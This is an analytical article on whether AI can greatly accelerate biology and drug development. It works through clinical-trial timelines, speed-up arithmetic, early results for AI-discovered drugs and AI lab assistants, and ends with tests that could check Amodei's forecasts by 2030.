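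The microbiologist Anirban Mahapatra, writing in Hindustan Times, points out that scientists identified a faulty protein called KRAS as a cause of cancer almost forty years before the first drug aimed directly at it won approval in 2021. For most of that time, they didn't know how to make a drug that would bind to it. With Alzheimer's, scientists developed drugs that clear amyloid, the protein that builds up in patients' brains, and found that clearing it slows the disease only modestly. With more intelligence, they might have found where a drug could bind to KRAS sooner, since that was largely a chemistry problem. It is harder to see how anyone could have known what clearing amyloid would do without trying it in people.

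Amodei replies that he is describing an AI that does everything a biologist does, rather than one that only analyses existing data. It would design experiments, direct laboratory staff or robots, and invent new ways to measure things. Many of the major discoveries on his list were measurement tools. If AI can produce better tools, a shortage of measurements is a reason to expect it to have a large effect.

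The disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI could get more measurements. Robots already do some routine laboratory work, but Kimmel says they still have trouble with biology research, which involves many small adjustments by hand. Transformer expects robots that can handle struggling mouse pups to be years, if not decades, away. Until then, AI would need skilled people in laboratories, and their number would limit how many experiments it could run.

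There is also evidence that analysis slows research down. Anthropic and the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, told Fortune (2026) that analysing data, labelling it and coordinating people can stretch projects into years. In OpenAI's survey, 51.8% of scientists said limited time or staff held back their work, while only 25.5% named difficulty in checking or reproducing results. AI could relieve staff shortages fairly soon, at least for desk work. But the survey covered scientists in many fields and doesn't show how much of the time they lacked was for laboratory work.

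### When one step speeds up

Suppose a drug takes 11 years to develop, with four years for discovery and seven for human trials and approval. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, that step takes 0.4 years and the whole process takes 7.4, so the drug arrives only about 1.5 times as fast. The table shows what happens if other steps speed up too.

| Change | Discovery | Trials and approval | Total | Speed-up |
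|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 7 years | 11 years | 1 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.4 | 7 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Discovery takes no time | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1.6 |
| Discovery ten times faster, trials twice as fast | 0.4 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Discovery ten times faster, trials take one year | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 7.9 |

Even a perfect AI chemist couldn't make drug development more than 1.6 times faster if trials took as long as they do now. Yancopoulos's doubts about cutting development from 15 years to five are therefore reasonable unless trials get shorter. Saving time on smaller steps helps even less. Anthropic's founders write that the company's AI can cut trial report writing from months to minutes. If that saved three months out of 11 years, the drug would arrive about 2% sooner.

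### More drugs from the same slow process

AI could still greatly increase the number of new drugs approved each year, even if it doesn't speed up trials. About 10% of the drugs that enter human trials succeed, so if companies start trials of 100 drugs a year, about ten are approved each year, whether trials take seven years or twelve. If AI let companies start trials of 300 drugs a year and doubled the success rate to 20%, approvals would eventually rise to about 60 a year.

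However, the extra drugs would arrive late. If AI of this kind appeared at the start of 2028, the first drugs it discovered would enter trials about five months later and win approval in mid-2035. Over the ten years to the start of 2038, the industry would get 74 drugs at the old rate and then 156 at the new one, for a total of 230, compared with 100 without AI. Yearly output would rise sixfold, but the first decade would produce only 2.3 times as many drugs.

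More trials would also need more patients, doctors and money. If companies could still test only 100 drugs a year, the higher success rate alone would double approvals to 20. Fewer patients would then spend months in trials of drugs that don't work.

### Could a clinical trial take one year?

The most optimistic forecasts depend on much shorter clinical trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, and doctors need a large trial to tell an effect that small from chance. He points out that COVID-19 vaccines, which worked very well, were approved in nine months, and he thinks a year from start to finish could become normal for excellent drugs.

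The statistics support part of this argument. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so doubling the effect cuts the number to about a quarter. Suppose a trial needs 1,000 patients, recruits 20 a month, and follows the last patient for two years. It takes 74 months, 50 of them for recruitment. A drug with twice the effect needs 250 patients and 36.5 months. But however large the effect is, the trial takes at least 24 months if doctors have to wait two years to see the outcome.

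Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, argues that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Rats are an unusually good guide to how osteoporosis drugs work in people, and 83.7% of the drugs succeed in phase III, the last and largest stage of trials, compared with an average of 57.8% for all diseases. Yet a phase III trial follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because researchers must wait for enough of them to break a bone. Each trial costs $500 million to $1 billion, and only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

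This is strong evidence that better odds don't make trials faster, but it is less informative about the drugs Amodei has in mind, which would have much larger effects. New osteoporosis drugs have to beat good existing ones, so the differences are modest even when the trials succeed. A drug that stopped Alzheimer's completely would have almost no competition, and its trial could be far smaller.

Safety limits how small a trial can be, though. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance that it appears at least once. Doctors may accept that risk for people dying of cancer, but they will be much more careful with a pill that healthy people take for decades to prevent heart disease.

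The COVID-19 vaccines could also be tested faster than most medicines because the disease was spreading so quickly. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial enrolled about 43,000 people and needed only 170 cases for its final analysis, which it recorded in less than four months. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia would take years to record that many.

Researchers can shorten the wait by measuring a surrogate endpoint, something that changes earlier, such as a substance in the blood that predicts later illness. Regulators use surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of approvals for solid tumours, and Teslo cites a 2015 study that found 112% more private research investment in blood cancers. But getting bone density approved as a surrogate for fractures took 12 years, mainly because companies kept their trial data separate and nobody had much reason to pay for the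 work.

Amodei wants regulators to prepare now to accept AI simulations in place of some tests, such as some animal toxicity studies. Teslo thinks AI will need much more human data before its predictions are good enough, so she would start by making small early trials faster. She prefers the Australian system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and the regulator only has to be notified. Drug industry leaders told her that patients there start treatment about twice as fast as in the United States. The two proposals are compatible, and both depend more on governments than on AI.

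### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

By November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any drug from a company built around AI, according to Mint. Only a few such companies, including Insilico Medicine and Generate Biomedicines, had got a drug into late-stage trials. This is partly because trials take years, and a drug discovered in 2022 would normally still be in them. A recent lack of money isn't the cause, since investors put $8.4 billion into AI drug discovery in 2025, about twice as much as in 2023.

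Jayatunga and colleagues collected the early results in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 (about 88%) had succeeded, far above the industry's usual rate. Of ten that had finished phase II, which tests whether a drug works, four had succeeded, which is about normal. If AI-discovered drugs succeed in phase III at the same 58% rate as other drugs, about 20% of those entering trials would succeed in all three phases (0.88 × 0.4 × 0.58), twice the usual 10%.

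The phase I result is unlikely to be luck, but it mostly shows that AI can design molecules that people tolerate. Companies may also have chosen targets that others had already shown to be safe. The phase II result matters more for Amodei's forecast, but it comes from only ten trials, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

The best single result comes from rentosertib, Insilico's drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. In a trial that Xu and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But each group had fewer than 20 people and the uncertainty ranges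 overlapped, so a larger trial could find a much smaller benefit.

Rentosertib also shows that the discovery stage has got faster. Insilico has said that it went from target to candidate in about 18 months. If discovery fell from four years to 1.5 and the rest stayed the same, the 11-year total would fall to 8.5, making the whole process only 1.3 times as fast. But more than three years passed between the first human trials and the publication of the phase II results.

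Supporters of AI sometimes credit it with medicines it only helped develop. After good news about Moderna's cancer vaccine in August 2026, people on X presented the vaccine as an AI discovery. Transformer points out that scientists used machine learning to develop it, but that human trials began before ChatGPT's launch.

### AI assistants in the laboratory

In tests, AI research assistants have saved a lot of time on some tasks. Mahapatra describes how Biomni, an assistant for biologists, analysed 458 files from wearable sensors in less than an hour, a job its developers estimate would have taken a person about 60 hours. Biomni also planned a CRISPR experiment that scientists carried out successfully. But if analysis takes a fifth of a project's time, making it 60 times faster makes the whole project only about 1.2 times faster.

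Another system, Robin, covered more of the research process. Scientists asked it for possible treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It read 551 papers in half an hour and suggested drugs that might help cells at the back of the eye clear away waste. Scientists tested several of the drugs in cells, and two worked. Robin then analysed the results and proposed the next experiment. This is a contribution to research, but the tests didn't show that either drug protects sight, and many drugs that work in cells fail in people.

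OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs automated laboratories, had robots do the experiments as well. An AI system proposed recipes for making a protein, and the robots tested them and sent back the results. After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, the cost per gram was 40% lower than the benchmark. The experiment suited AI well because each test was quick and gave a number that the AI could try to improve. It also fits Amodei's picture of research, since thousands of experiments ran in parallel but the six rounds had to happen in order.

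Anthropic, which runs its own biology laboratory, says its model Claude designed small proteins that attach to the nerve poisons in scorpion venom and helped at each step in finding the structure of a particle from simple, bacteria-like cells. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that Claude also found a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes. If the machine proves useful, it would be close to the kind of major discovery that Amodei counts, but nobody has yet shown that it can edit genes as well as CRISPR.

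In everyday use, AI seems to save scientists time without taking over research. The scientists in OpenAI's survey estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. The real saving may be smaller, since this is their own estimate and software engineers have overestimated how much AI helps them. EconoTimes also reports that only 0.4% of the scientific messages in a separate sample of users asked AI to carry out a whole research project, while most of the others were about ordinary work such as reading and writing.

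### What could be visible by 2030

Drug approvals and life expectancy won't settle the argument by 2030, because they respond to discoveries only after many years.

The number of phase II successes should be much more informative. If the usual success rate is 30% and AI raises it to 60%, the chance of at least ten successes in 20 trials rises from about 5% to about 87%. Enough trials of AI-discovered drugs should have finished by 2030 to run this comparison, provided analysts decide in advance which drugs count as AI-discovered.

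The number of drugs entering trials should also rise if AI makes discovery much faster. A rise alone would be weak evidence, because companies could use AI to produce many poor candidates. A large rise with a steady or higher phase II success rate would be strong evidence that AI is finding more good drugs.

Major discoveries should show a change even sooner. If biology normally produces one a year, a year with at least three would happen by chance about 8% of the time, but 20 in two years would be almost impossible without a real acceleration. People would have to agree beforehand on what counts as major, since a company will be tempted to call its own discoveries major. This would be a fair test of the 2024 essay only if powerful AI had already existed for a year or two.

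Biologists could also test whether a lack of data is the main obstacle, as critics claim. They could ask AI systems to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done yet, such as whether a plant gene will work in *E. coli*, or which of several drugs will do best in an early trial. Large improvements in these predictions without much new data would mean the critics are wrong. If the predictions improve only where laboratories have first collected data, progress will depend on how fast people and robots can collect it, as the critics expect.

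Amodei's statement to investors can be tested more strictly because it came with a deadline. Trials now take seven or eight years, so drugs that nearly eliminate cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would have to enter trials by about 2029 for those diseases to be relics by November 2036. If no such drugs are in trials by the end of 2030, and trials don't get faster, the forecast will almost certainly fail.
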